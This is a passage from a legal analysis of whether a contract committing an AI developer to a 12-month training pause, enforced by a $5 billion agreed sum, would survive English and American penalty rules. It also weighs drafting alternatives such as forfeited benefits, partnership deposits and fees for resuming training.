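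Judges would probably compare the agreed sum with something more familiar. In ParkingEye they compared the £85 charge with local authority penalties outside London, which were capped at £50 or £70 depending on the offence, and with the £100 above which the trade association required its members to justify a charge. The nearest equivalents for AI differ widely. California's frontier AI statute has a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, one five-thousandth of the agreed sum. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, that would be about $2 billion, two-fifths of the agreed sum. Neither law deals with a broken promise to pause, but the European maximum at least shows that a legislature has considered sums in the billions an acceptable response to misconduct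 by an AI company.

A second measure is what it takes to make the developer keep its promise. Lord Mance observed that a much smaller parking charge would not have been an effective deterrent. Similarly, it is hard to call $5 billion extravagant if the developer would still profit from the breach, as in the earlier example where it gained $8 billion. The legal test is slightly different, because it compares the sum with the holder's interest and not with the developer's gain. A charity with a trivial interest could not justify a huge sum merely by showing that the developer was very rich. But if the interest is serious and nobody can price it, the amount needed to protect it is a sensible limit, and a judge could accept $5 billion on that basis without having to accept $500 billion.

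The developer can answer much of this by pointing out that the relevant interest is the charity's interest in this developer's pause, not in the survival of humanity. If every other laboratory goes on training, one company's 12-month pause may make the public little safer, which is Anthropic's own objection to pausing alone. A small reduction in risk supports a smaller sum. The charity could reply that the developer is at the frontier and that delaying the most capable model by a year is valuable in itself. Alternatively, it could collect matching promises from the other developers, so that each breach would threaten the whole arrangement, much as one garage's discount threatened Dunlop's price list. But matching promises would also attract the attention of the competition authorities.

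### One flat sum for trivial and grave breaches

The developer's best argument is that the covenant imposes the same $5 billion for every run above the threshold. This argument applies to all three holders and does not depend on theories about catastrophe. The developer would owe the full sum if an engineer misjudged a job and it finished 1% over the limit, if a team started a forbidden run by mistake and stopped it within an hour, or if the company secretly spent the year training the most powerful model in the world. This is because the developer breaks the covenant as soon as it "starts" a run.

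Under Lord Dunedin's third test, such a clause is presumed to be a penalty, and the same feature was one reason the landlord lost in Vivienne Westwood. Even after the lender won the 2024 appeal, Cooley's *Court of Appeal Provides Comfort to Lenders on Default Interest Clauses* warned that a single response to every breach had been considered a "hallmark" of a penalty and advised parties to tailor their clauses to different kinds of breach. Mizgajski's *The Penalty Rule* concluded from the first Houssein trial that if any element of a clause is penal, the whole clause is unenforceable. The developer could then try to defeat the whole clause by showing that $5 billion is excessive for the accidental hour, without having to show that it is excessive for the secret year-long run.

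There are reasonable answers to this objection. Lord Parker said in Dunlop that the presumption of a penalty is weak where every breach causes the same kind of damage, even if the amount varies, and Lord Mance applied this to Makdessi's various promises not to compete. The example covenant contains only one promise, and every breach of it creates the same kind of risk. The Supreme Court also upheld the £85 parking charge in ParkingEye, although a motorist who overstayed by a minute owed as much as one who stayed all day. And in Philips Hong Kong v Attorney General of Hong Kong (1993), the Privy Council warned against striking down a clause because it would be harsh in unlikely hypothetical cases.

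These answers probably suffice for a deliberate breach of a carefully negotiated covenant, but they are less convincing when the sum is $5 billion. A motorist can afford an unfair £85, and ParkingEye had an appeals procedure and a code of practice that called for a reasonable period to leave. The example covenant has nothing similar. Makdessi's loss of $44.2 million for unpaid help to a competitor was severe, but the judges could say that any disloyalty showed he could no longer be trusted. That reasoning is harder to apply to an accidental training run, which shows only that somebody made a mistake.

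The parties can fix most of this weakness when they draft the covenant. They could exclude a run that the developer reports and stops within 48 hours, charge $50 million for a small overshoot, and keep the $5 billion for a run that the board approved or that continued after a warning. They should also specify whether a second forbidden run costs another $5 billion, which the present wording leaves unclear. After the 2025 judgment in Houssein, A&O Shearman's *Clause for concern* similarly advised cautious lenders to list every legitimate interest that the clause protects and check the rate against each one. A flat sum would give the holder a right to collect $5 billion for an accident, which it would rarely want to exercise, and would give the developer its best chance of paying nothing for a deliberate breach.

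## How American courts judge an agreed sum: Columbia University v D'Agostino and Brazen v Bell Atlantic

Under section 356(1) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the parties may fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable given the holder's expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. American courts refuse, on grounds of public policy, to enforce an unreasonably large sum. According to the Washington Court of Appeals (1989), the present wording dates from 1979 and matches the rule in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that almost every state has adopted for sales of goods.

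An English judge can weigh any legitimate interest the holder has in the pause, but an American judge mainly considers the loss a breach would cause the holder. The parties have more freedom to set the sum when that loss is hard to prove. LegalSifter, a company that makes contract-review software, says that declaring in the contract that a sum is not a penalty does little for the parties. Under the Restatement's official comment, a court will not enforce a substantial sum if the breach clearly caused no loss at all. The charity's position is close to that extreme.

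### New York, Delaware and California

The Restatement summarises American law but does not bind anyone, and each state has its own version of the rule. A frontier developer would most likely contract under the law of New York, Delaware or California.

In *JMD Holding Corp. v Congress Fin. Corp* (2005), Judge Read set out the test for New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. The party resisting payment has to show either that the loss was easy to calculate when the parties signed, or that the sum is conspicuously disproportionate to the losses they could then foresee. The case concerned a $40 million credit line with a fee for ending it early, which fell from 2% to 1% of the maximum credit over the term. The borrower ended it 13 months early and owed $600,000. It argued that the lender had lost nothing, because the agreement had never obliged it to borrow. Judge Read answered that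 the lender had to keep $40 million available throughout and had turned down other business to do so. The borrower's only evidence was a statement by its president repeating its lawyer's argument, which was not enough to show a penalty.

Delaware courts ask whether the loss was uncertain and whether the amount is reasonable. *Delaware Court Casts Doubt on the Enforceability of Liquidated Damages Provision* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2018) explains that they judge the uncertainty as of the date of the contract. Delaware courts are also reluctant to interfere with commercial bargains. In *Unbound Partners Limited Partnership v. Invoy Holdings Inc*, the lender of an unpaid $2 million loan relied on a clause that doubled the debt on default. Wallace (2021) accepted that the clause might prove to be a penalty but refused to dismiss the $4 million claim before hearing evidence.

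Under *California Civil Code section 1671*, an agreed sum in a commercial contract is valid unless the party attacking it proves that it was unreasonable in the circumstances when the parties made the contract. California judges interpret "unreasonable" in light of older cases about compensation. Under *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan Assn* (1998), the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the range of losses the parties could have anticipated. In that case, a property developer who repaid a $2.3 million loan early was charged about $113,000, or six months' interest, only because he had made one interest payment late. The California Supreme Court struck out the charge because it had nothing to do with what a late payment costs a lender. Justice Werdegar added that a sum may be meant to encourage performance as long as it is also a reasonable attempt to anticipate loss.

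All three states therefore look mainly at the date of signing, whereas the Restatement also allows a court to look at the actual loss. In practice, judges find it hard to ignore later events. In July 2024 a Delaware trial court refused to enforce a $100,000 sum against a doctor who had gone to work for a competing hospital, because her former employer had sold its assets and closed before she left. This account comes from *Appellee Heather Barton, M.D.'s Answering Brief* (McMackin and Bounds, 2024), which the doctor's lawyers wrote for the employer's appeal. Delaware courts consider agreed sums in employees' non-compete promises "particularly suspect" because an employee needs to earn a living, so the decision may not apply to a contract between companies.

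### Columbia University and the supermarket

Columbia University let a shop in New York to D'Agostino, a supermarket chain, on a 15-year lease. After 13 years the chain was in financial difficulty, and the two sides signed a surrender agreement. D'Agostino would leave and pay $261,751.73 in instalments, and Columbia would release it from the rest of the lease. If D'Agostino missed an instalment and still did not pay after a warning, it would owe all the rent for the remainder of the lease.

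D'Agostino moved out and paid the first two instalments, of $43,000 each. Columbia let the premises to someone else a month later. D'Agostino then missed four monthly payments of $15,977.43, and Columbia sued for $1,020,125.15 plus interest and other charges. It turned down an offer of the whole outstanding balance, $175,751.73.

The Court of Appeals held by four votes to three that the clause was a penalty. Rivera (2020), in *Trustees of Columbia Univ. in the City of N.Y. v D'Agostino Supermarkets*, reasoned for the majority that the surrender agreement was a new contract, that D'Agostino had broken it only by paying late, and that the law already compensates late payment with interest. She noted that D'Agostino would have owed the same $1 million if it had missed only the last instalment. She put the claim at seven and a half times what Columbia would have received from full performance,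 but by the figures in her judgment it was 3.9 times that amount, or 5.8 times the unpaid balance.

Chief Judge DiFiore, dissenting, thought the majority had compared the sum with the wrong thing. In her view, Columbia had given up a valuable claim to future rent in return for prompt payment, and the clause restored that claim if the payment did not come. She wanted to judge the bargain by what both sides knew when they signed it, when Columbia could not be sure of finding a new tenant. The majority referred to the foreseeable loss, but it also mentioned that Columbia had lost no rent by reletting.

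The developer would cite this case to argue that New York judges will strike out a clause that two well-advised organisations negotiated freely. English courts, by contrast, strongly presume that such parties are the best judges of what is legitimate. The holder would reply that a forbidden training run is nothing like a late payment, because nobody can calculate the damage from losing a year in a technological race as they can for a payment of $176,000 that arrives a few months late.

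### Bell Atlantic and NYNEX

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld a much larger sum in *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic Corporation* (1997). Bell Atlantic and NYNEX, two regional telephone companies, agreed to merge in 1996. Under the agreement, either company would pay the other $200 million if a competing bidder appeared and the merger then failed for certain reasons. It would pay a further $350 million if it completed a deal with a competitor within 18 months.

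The negotiators had a record of how they reached the combined $550 million. They considered the other mergers each company would miss while committed to this one, the expense of the negotiations, the likelihood of a higher bid, and the fees Delaware courts had approved before. The total was about 2% of Bell Atlantic's $28 billion market value.

A Bell Atlantic stockholder argued that the fee was a penalty meant to pressure stockholders into approving the merger, but the court upheld it. Congress had just rewritten telecommunications law and the technology was changing fast, so the loss was almost impossible to forecast accurately. The court said that when losses are this uncertain, it would reject an agreed sum only if it is unconscionable or "not rationally related to any measure of damages a party might conceivably sustain".

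The court applied this test because the agreement described the fee as liquidated damages. Bell Atlantic's lawyer said at the hearing that the phrase was boilerplate, but the judges answered that the parties could not disavow their own wording. The label can therefore determine which test applies, though not whether the sum passes it.

Brazen is the closest American precedent for a very large agreed sum in a fast-moving industry, but neither company that made the bargain was trying to escape it. The 2% figure is also hard to apply to a pause contract. A developer worth $500 billion could say that $5 billion is only 1% of its value, but that value gives very little idea of what a charity loses when the developer trains a model. In a merger, the size of the companies gives at least some idea of what the disappointed partner has lost.

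### A hypothetical loss for the rival

Suppose the rival has annual revenue of $40 billion and a breach would cost it 5% of one year's revenue, or $2 billion in sales. If half of those sales would have been profit, the loss is $1 billion, and the agreed sum of $5 billion is five times as large.

No American court uses a fixed multiple, and the decided cases would not support one. In *Addressing Sys. & Prods., Inc. v Friedman* (2009), decided by the New York Appellate Division, First Department, two businesses had promised not to compete with each other. The agreed sum was $158,333, just over five times the $30,782 in damages that the claimant later calculated. The court enforced the sum because it had to be compared with the losses foreseeable at signing, and the other side had offered no evidence of those. The court added that a clause can give the parties an incentive to perform without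 being a penalty, so long as it is not grossly out of proportion to foreseeable loss. The sum in D'Agostino was unenforceable at a similar ratio, 5.8 times the unpaid balance.

The rival should therefore prepare a range of forecasts before it signs, because customers lost to a secretly trained model might never return, or might come back within a few months when the rival released its own. If the rival lost 10% of its revenue for two and a half years at the same profit margin, the loss would be $5 billion. The rival would have a respectable case in both states, but a noticeably safer one in Delaware. A Delaware judge could uphold the agreed sum based on the $5 billion forecast, because the loss is conceivable and the sum is rationally related to it. A New York judge looks for a reasonable proportion to the probable loss, and might consider $1 billion the more probable figure.

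It also matters how the parties chose the number. The New York Appellate Division, First Department, which upheld the sum in 2009, rejected one in *Levin v Salvini* (2026). Partners in a South American consulting group had each agreed to pay a "fine" of $1 million if they competed with it. The fine had been $20,000 until the partners raised it in 2015, according to New York Business Divorce (2026), a law blog. A jury found that two of them had set up a competing firm. But the founder testified that he had chosen the amount with "no mathematics" to discourage competition, and a director said it equalled the group's entire pre-tax revenue for 2014. The contract also allowed the other partners to claim their actual damages as well as the fine, which the court took as further evidence of a penalty. After nine years of litigation, the founder recovered nothing for the breach and had to pay his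 former partners their unpaid distributions.

Stating in the contract that the $5 billion exists to secure the pause would help the holder in England, but in New York the developer could use that statement as evidence against the holder. The parties therefore need to choose the governing law before they draft the clause. For an American court, they should attach a calculation of the rival's expected loss and say that the agreed sum replaces any other claim for damages. They can keep the right to an injunction, but if a judge stopped the run after a month, the developer would object to paying for a full year's lost pause.

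The developer still has to prove that the agreed sum is a penalty. In *Pti Imp, LLC v Software Sculptures Consulting, Inc*, a tile buyer missed its minimum purchases, and the contract entitled the supplier to take over a property owned by the buyer's affiliate. New York's Appellate Division, Second Department, enforced the arrangement in May 2026 because the buyer had produced no evidence about the supplier's probable losses.

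### The investor and the charity

The fund in the earlier example feared that a serious AI accident would take 1%, or $5 billion, off its $500 billion portfolio. An English court could treat protection against that fall as a legitimate interest worth $5 billion. An American court would ask how likely the breach was to cause the fall. If a forbidden training run raised the probability of the accident by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $50 million, and the agreed sum would be 100 times that. The fund would prefer Delaware, where courts can count a loss that might conceivably occur, though none has applied that phrase to a remote catastrophe. It could more safely claim the $250 million it paid for the promise, which is a real cost and easy to prove.

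The charity is in the weakest position because it expects to lose no money, no matter when the court compares the agreed sum with the loss. The harm it fears would fall on the public, and Levin v Salvini suggests that harm to others is not enough. In that case the founder offered a spreadsheet of losses, but the group's operating companies had suffered them, and neither he nor the holding fund could recover someone else's loss. The closed medical practice in Delaware lost for a similar reason.

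American courts have sometimes enforced agreed sums for breaches that caused no obvious financial loss. In United States v Bethlehem Steel (1907), the Supreme Court enforced a charge of $35 a day for the late delivery of gun carriages that the government had ordered during the war with Spain. The case resembles Clydebank, which concerned torpedo boats. But the US government had accepted a higher bid to get faster delivery, and the charge reflected the difference in price.

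The charity could make itself look more like that buyer. If it gave the developer $50 million worth of safety auditing in return for the promise, a breach would waste that money. It might also estimate how much more safety research it would have to fund to make up for the lost year. Either figure could support an agreed sum in the tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, but not one near $5 billion. A charity with a flat $5 billion clause would probably lose in New York and California and be lucky to win in Delaware.

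### A sum that rises with each month of training

A flat sum causes problems in American courts, as it does in English ones. In *Xco International Inc. v. Pacific Scientific Company*, Posner (2004) observed that most of the clauses courts strike down set the same amount for every breach, however serious. Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law.

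XCO had sold its patents on heat-sensitive cables to a buyer that agreed to pay the fees to keep them in force. The buyer let several of the European patents lapse. The contract fixed damages at $100,000 for each year from termination until the last patent expired, which came to $600,000. Nobody could say how much competition the patents would have prevented. Judge Posner enforced the clause because the damages rose with the number of years of protection XCO had lost. He said that a single payment of $500,000 would have been open to challenge, because the buyer would have owed it even for missing the final fee six months before the last patent expired.

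The example covenant could follow the same pattern, with the developer owing $100 million for each month of forbidden training, prorated by day. A one-day accident would then cost about $3.3 million, which is not extravagant for a frontier company, and a full year would cost $1.2 billion, close to the rival's estimated loss of $1 billion. Dividing the $5 billion into 12 monthly payments of $417 million would also tie the sum to the length of the breach, but each payment would still be five times the estimated monthly loss.

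Time is also an imperfect measure of the rival's loss. A developer that used twice as many chips could finish the same model in roughly half the time and owe half as much. A charge based on computation above the threshold would track the loss more closely, and the parties must already measure computation to know whether a breach has occurred.

Some American courts would help a holder that had kept the flat sum. Posner said in XCO that if a clause covers both serious and trivial breaches, a judge should enforce it only for the serious ones. New York's older cases differ. Judge Read recalled one from 1920 that treated such a clause as unenforceable if the sum was excessive for any breach it covered, and another from 1923 that enforced the agreed sum for a material breach although the wording also covered trivial ones. A developer that had trained secretly for a year could not count on avoiding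 payment by arguing that the same sum would be excessive for an accidental breach.

The redrafted clause is much more likely to be enforced, but it deters much less. The developer that stood to gain $8 billion from a forbidden run would pay $1.2 billion and keep $6.8 billion. American courts are most willing to enforce a sum that only compensates the holder, and such a sum will not stop a developer with that much to gain.

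### The dispute over the rule itself

Judges and economists have long argued about whether sophisticated companies need any protection from penalties. Posner (1985) made the best-known judicial criticism of the rule against penalties in *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co*, but still applied the rule.

Carborundum made an abrasive powder for the steel industry and hired Lake River to bag and distribute it. Lake River had to buy an $89,000 bagging system, so it insisted that Carborundum ship at least 22,500 tons over three years or pay the full price for that amount, about $533,000. Demand for steel collapsed, Carborundum shipped only 12,000 tons, and Lake River claimed the remaining $241,000.

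Posner saw a good commercial reason for such a clause. A company that agrees to pay heavily if it breaks a promise makes that promise more credible, and some worthwhile contracts would not be made without that assurance. Much the same argument supports attaching a sum to a pause. A developer that puts $5 billion at risk gives its rivals more reason to believe it will stop training than one that only announces it will.

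Posner then gave the economic argument against penalties, that they deter efficient breaches. If a breach would cost the victim $12,000 and earn the other party an extra $20,000, a penalty of $25,000 would prevent it and waste the $8,000 difference. He doubted that this justified the rule against penalties, since the parties can weigh that risk when they negotiate. He called it at best paternalistic to protect large corporations from their own contracts.

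But Illinois law governed, and a federal judge had no authority to change it. The clause failed because it did not deduct the costs Lake River would save by not bagging the powder, so it always gave Lake River more than it had lost. Lake River had expected to make $107,000 from the contract. It would have made $444,000 if Carborundum had defaulted on the first day, and $260,000 on the actual facts. The amount due fell as Carborundum shipped more powder, but not by enough. A monthly charge in a pause covenant could fail in the same way if it were too high.

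Posner cited Charles Goetz and Robert Scott, whose article *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* (1977) made a fuller case for enforcement. They imagined a devoted basketball fan who charters a bus to see his team in a tournament. If the bus never arrives, a court will refund the fare and perhaps a little more, because it cannot measure how much the game meant to him. The fan could protect himself by paying the bus company extra to promise him a large sum if the bus fails to arrive. The company is a sensible insurer because it controls whether the bus arrives. Goetz and Scott concluded that courts should enforce such promises unless the bargaining process was unfair.

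The safety charity is in much the same position as the fan. It places a high value on performance, ordinary damages leave out that value, and the developer fully controls whether it trains. Their reasoning implies that a court should enforce the agreed $5 billion, whatever loss the charity's accounts show.

Kenneth Clarkson, Roger Miller and Timothy Muris replied in 1978 that a sum larger than the loss gives the party entitled to it a reason to want a breach and perhaps to bring one about. In the hypothetical, the rival would lose $1 billion from a forbidden run and collect $5 billion, so it might be tempted to leave the threshold ambiguous or to delay a warning that would have stopped the run early. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring the rival to report suspected breaches promptly. A related objection is that two companies can use an agreed sum to harm a third, for example by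 making it too expensive for a customer to switch to a new supplier. This concern applies to a covenant between rivals, but antitrust law addresses it directly.

The efficient-breach argument is weaker for a pause covenant than for a contract to bag abrasive powder, as in Lake River. It assumes that a breach affects only the two parties, so nobody is worse off once the victim has been compensated. Supporters of a pause believe that frontier training puts the public at risk. If they are right, comparing the developer's $8 billion profit with its rival's $1 billion in compensation leaves out most of the harm. A judge might well find this objection persuasive, but most American courts have considered themselves as bound by the penalty rule as Posner did. In XCO, almost 20 years after Lake River, he was still calling the rule "one of the abiding mysteries of the common law".

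### Choosing the governing law

A Californian developer can usually agree to another state's law, and New York and Delaware make this especially easy for a contract of this size. Under section 5-1401 of New York's General Obligations Law, parties to a transaction worth at least $250,000 may choose New York law even if neither they nor the contract has any connection with the state. A companion section lets them sue in New York's courts if the transaction is worth at least $1 million. In IRB-Brasil Resseguros v Inepar (2012), the Court of Appeals confirmed that a New York judge should apply the chosen law without first asking which state has the closest connection.

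Delaware has a similar statute for contracts of $100,000 or more, and many developers are incorporated there. But a court can still override the parties' choice of law. In Ascension Insurance v Underwood (2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to apply Delaware law to a Californian's non-compete promise, because California had a strong policy against such promises and a greater interest in the dispute. A developer could try the same argument against a pause covenant, but it should be harder to win after Ixchel, where California's Supreme Court accepted that restraints between businesses can be reasonable.

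A California court would follow Nedlloyd Lines v Superior Court (1992) and apply the law chosen in the contract if that law has a substantial relationship to the parties or their transaction, or if there is another reasonable basis for the choice. It would still refuse if the chosen law conflicts with a fundamental policy of California and California has a materially greater interest than the chosen state. New York and Delaware law would rarely cause a conflict, because both states' penalty rules are also based on loss.

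English law is a more doubtful choice because a California court might not apply it. A charity based in London, or a developer with a London laboratory, would supply the necessary connection. But the developer would argue that the English test deprives it of section 1671's protection. It could cite the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Honchariw v. FJM Private Mortgage Fund LLC* (2022), which let borrowers challenge an arbitrator's award because that section expresses a "well-defined and dominant" public policy. The holder could answer that England also refuses to enforce penalties and only defines them differently.

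New York looks more promising for a holder with an English-law contract. In Welsbach Electric v MasTec (2006), a subcontract governed by Florida law provided that the subcontractor would be paid only if the main contractor was. New York treats such clauses as void on public policy grounds, but the Court of Appeals applied Florida law and enforced the clause. The judges reserved the public policy exception for foreign laws that are "truly obnoxious", and the English rule in the UK Supreme Court's decision on parking charges is unlikely to meet that standard.

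### Taking an English judgment to America

The holder could avoid much of this argument by suing in England first. The contract would need a clause in which the developer accepts the English courts' jurisdiction. If every other element of the deal were Californian, an English judge would still have to apply any Californian rules that parties cannot contract out of, quite possibly including the penalty rule. Involving a London charity, or adding another real international element, should avoid that problem.

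An English judgment for $5 billion would be worth little without access to the developer's American assets. No treaty in force between the two countries requires American courts to recognise it, so recognition would depend on state law. California, Delaware and New York have adopted the Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act, under which courts generally recognise a final foreign money judgment without retrying the case. The Act does not cover a judgment for "a fine or other penalty", and a court may refuse recognition if the judgment is repugnant to public policy.

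"Penalty" means something different here than in contract law. In Huntington v Attrill (1892), the US Supreme Court held that an award is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong to the public rather than remedying a wrong to a private person. The federal appeals court for California took the same approach in De Fontbrune v Wofsy (2016). A French court had awarded €2 million against an American art publisher for repeatedly reproducing photographs of Picasso's work in defiance of an earlier order. The appeals court held that this was not a fine or penalty, largely because the money went to the owner of the rights and not to the state. An agreed sum payable to a contracting party should pass this test fairly easily.

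The public policy exception is also narrow. In Southwest Livestock v Ramón (1999), a federal appeals court recognised a Mexican judgment on a loan with 48% interest, although a Texas court would have considered the rate usurious. Under the Texas statute then in force, the court could consider only whether the underlying claim was repugnant to public policy, and a claim for an unpaid debt was not. The current Act also allows a court to consider the judgment itself, so a developer in California could argue that awarding $5 billion to a charity that suffered no loss is repugnant, even if an ordinary contract claim is not. A rival would face the more serious objection that it was asking an American court to collect money for breach of a pact that American antitrust law forbids.

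An English judgment is still the charity's most promising way to collect a large sum from an American developer, but the charity would have to argue its case carefully. If it persuaded the London judge that the $5 billion was meant to protect the public, the developer's lawyers would cite that finding in San Francisco as proof that the sum punished a public wrong.

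## Stakes, prices and bonds in place of a sum for breach: Cantor Fitzgerald v Ainslie

An agreed sum small enough to satisfy an American court may be too small to stop a developer that expects to gain $8 billion by training. The penalty rule applies when a party must pay because it broke a promise, so drafters try to make the money depend on something other than a breach. The parties to the example covenant could offer the developer a benefit that it loses by training, sell it the right to train, hold a deposit, or obtain a bank's undertaking to pay. The leading American decision on forfeiting a benefit, Cantor Fitzgerald v Ainslie, concerns six people who left a financial services firm.

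### The partners who left Cantor Fitzgerald

Cantor Fitzgerald is a Delaware limited partnership. A partner who left received a first payment within 90 days and further payments over the next four years. The firm could keep any later payment if he competed with it before that payment was due. Six partners who worked for its Hong Kong affiliate resigned in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. The firm withheld from each an amount ranging from just under $100,000 to more than $5 million, and they sued.

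The partnership agreement discouraged competition in two ways. The partners promised not to compete for two years, and the firm could seek an injunction if they broke that promise. A separate provision made the deferred payments conditional on a partner not competing for four years, but stated that it did not restrict anyone from competing. The trial court held that the promise was too broad to enforce. It then tested the condition as a restraint of trade and refused to enforce it too, largely because four years was too long.

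Traynor (2024), in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie*, reversed that decision for the state's Supreme Court. He treated staying out of competition as a condition precedent, an event that must happen before a duty to pay arises. A partner who fails to meet a condition has not broken a promise, so the money he loses is not damages, and the cases on liquidated damages did not apply. The condition also did not have to meet the reasonableness test for a promise not to compete, because the partners remained free to work for a competitor and often earned a great deal by doing so.

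Justice Traynor also relied on Delaware's partnership statute, which directs courts to give maximum effect to freedom of contract and allows partnership agreements to include penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary contract could not. He allowed for exceptions in cases of unconscionability, bad faith or other extraordinary circumstances.

Some states, including California and Illinois, test such conditions as restraints of trade. New York, like Delaware, generally enforces them against an employee who leaves voluntarily, on the view that the employee chose the new job over the benefit. In Cantor Fitzgerald, the trial judge took the first approach and the Delaware Supreme Court took the second.

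### Later Delaware decisions

Because of the partnership statute, it was unclear whether *Cantor Fitzgerald* covered ordinary contracts. Seitz (2024), in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, answered that it did. Rutledge managed a plant for a car-parts company on a salary of $109,000 and received company shares over several years. He agreed to give up the shares, or the proceeds from any he had sold, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one, and the company demanded eight years of proceeds, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

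Chief Justice Seitz held that Ainslie's reasoning applied to share awards and to benefits the employee had already received. He left open whether a court should review a repayment demand so long-lasting and harsh that an unsophisticated person had no real choice. A frontier developer could hardly claim to be unsophisticated. The ruling answered questions from a federal appeals court, which then returned the dispute to the trial court, according to BakerHostetler's *Delaware Is an Employee Choice State* (2025).

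A company called Fortiline tried to extend the principle. Its founder had left and set up a competitor, which recruited half of Fortiline's workforce. The employees' share option agreements banned them from competing for a year, anywhere in the United States, with any business in the parent company's group. A judge refused an injunction because the ban went far beyond what Fortiline needed. Fortiline then asked for damages instead, arguing that after Ainslie a promise did not have to be reasonable to support a claim for money.

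Zurn (2025), in *Fortiline, Inc. v. McCall*, rejected the argument. The test depends on what the clause demands of the employee, whatever remedy the company later chooses, so a clause that forbids competition must be reasonable even if the company seeks only money. The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Fortiline, Inc., et al. v. Hayne McCall* (2026), affirmed the decision for the reasons she gave.

The example covenant forbids training, so a Delaware judge could test it for reasonableness even if the holder claimed only the $5 billion. A 12-month ban on training runs above a stated threshold is much narrower than the covenant in Fortiline and would probably pass if the holder had a good reason for it. If it failed, the holder would lose both the agreed sum and the injunction.

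North American Fire v Doorly also affects how the parties should draft a conditional benefit. An employee had received stock units in return for promises not to compete, then forfeited them. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Rules Restrictive Covenants Survive Forfeiture* (2026) explains that the promises still had consideration, because a court looks for consideration at the time of the contract. An investor that withdrew a benefit after one forbidden training run could therefore still hold the developer to its promise for the rest of the year.

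The other decision arose from a company sale in which a third party held $7.75 million in escrow until the parties' agreement allowed its release. The buyer could claim on this money only if it gave notice in a prescribed form, and the seller said the buyer's notice was inadequate. Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Addresses Possible Excuse for Non-Compliance of Notice Provision* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court revived the seller's case but asked the trial court to consider excusing the buyer's mistake.

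Under the Restatement rule that the Delaware courts applied, a judge may excuse a party's failure to meet a condition if the resulting loss would be disproportionate and the condition was not a material part of the bargain. A developer that trained in secret for months could not use this rule, because the pause was the whole purpose of the contract. A developer that stopped an accidental run within an hour could reasonably argue that perfect compliance was not material. The parties should specify in the contract what happens after an accidental run, so that a judge does not have to decide whether to excuse it.

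### A benefit the developer loses if it resumes

In the simplest version for a pause, the investor promises the developer a reward of $5 billion at the end of 12 months if it has started no forbidden run. If the developer starts one, it receives nothing, and under Ainslie a Delaware court should not ask what loss the training caused the investor.

This arrangement is far more expensive for the holder, who must pay the $5 billion reward if the pause succeeds. An agreed sum for breach costs the holder nothing extra if the developer keeps its promise. The fund in the earlier example was willing to spend $250 million, too little to influence a developer that could gain $8 billion. The charity could offer only a small reward unless wealthy donors funded a larger one.

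A rival that could afford the reward would have an antitrust problem. In FTC v Actavis (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug company's large payment to keep a competitor's product off the market can violate antitrust law. Paying a competitor not to train a model looks similar, and looks harder to defend than two companies promising each other to pause.

If the investor paid the $5 billion in 12 equal monthly instalments, a developer that resumed training after nine months would lose only the last three, worth $1.25 billion. Rutledge's case suggests that the contract could also require the developer to repay the first nine. A single payment at the end is safer, because the investor would never have to recover money that the developer had already spent on chips.

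The contract should make the payment depend on whether the developer trains, not on whether it breaches the covenant. In Ainslie, the trial court held that the partners could not have breached an unenforceable promise, so they had not failed the condition based on breach. The condition based on competition did not have that weakness. JD Supra's *Delaware High Court “Course Corrects” Restrictive Covenant Consideration in Equity Grant Setting* also warns against confusing a forfeiture that punishes a breach with one that follows a permitted choice to compete.

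English law gives the holder less certainty. A reward for pausing would have a good chance of escaping the penalty rule because the developer earns it by pausing, much as three judges in Cavendish thought the sellers earned part of their price by staying loyal. But it could still be a restraint of trade. Under the pension rule in Bull v Pitney-Bowes (1967), a retired employee could lose his pension by working for a competitor, and the High Court held the rule void. An English judge would therefore ask whether the pause was reasonable, even if the developer had lost only a benefit by breaking it.

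#### A partnership funded by the developer

The developer could instead put up its own money, so the holder would not have to finance the reward. The developer would contribute $5 billion to a Delaware limited partnership. Under the partnership agreement, it would forfeit its share to the other partners if it started a forbidden run within 12 months. If it kept the pause, it would get the money back.

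This looks like a penalty, but Delaware's partnership statute allows penalties. The charity could be the other partner and would not need to show any loss of its own. Under American law, this may be its best chance of making $5 billion depend on the pause.

No court has considered a partnership formed for this purpose. The developer would argue that the partnership was really an ordinary contract, particularly if it did nothing except hold money. That argument would be weaker if the partnership had a real activity, such as funding safety research from the interest on the $5 billion. The partners in Ainslie had also benefited for years from a working business in which others bore the same risk of forfeiture. A developer that joined a new partnership with one charity would have a much more limited relationship with its partner, though it would have had excellent legal advice. If several competing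 developers became partners, they would still have to defend the arrangement under antitrust law.

Outside partnerships, law firms have begun to recommend conditional benefits for company sales. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) suggests giving the seller, separately from the purchase price, a benefit that it forfeits if it competes. An investor in a frontier developer could do the same by buying its shares at an ordinary price and promising a further payment for the pause.

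### A fee that buys the right to resume

A fee goes further than a forfeited benefit because the developer has to hand over money it already owns. The contract would replace the ban on certain training runs with a right to start one after paying the holder $5 billion. Lawyers call this alternative performance because the developer can perform the contract by pausing or by paying, and neither is a breach.

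In Blank v Borden (1974), a Californian homeowner had given a broker the exclusive right to sell her house. The contract let her withdraw it from sale early if she paid 6% of the asking price. The broker had not found a buyer when she withdrew it, but the California Supreme Court made her pay because the contract had given her a genuine choice. In Minnick v Clearwire (2012), Washington's highest court took the same view of a fee that internet customers paid to leave a fixed-term contract early.

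The English penalty rule also applies only to terms triggered by a breach of contract. In Office of Fair Trading v Abbey National (2008), the High Court held that most of the bank terms it considered on charges for unarranged overdrafts could not be penalties, because customers did not break their contracts by trying to spend more than they had.

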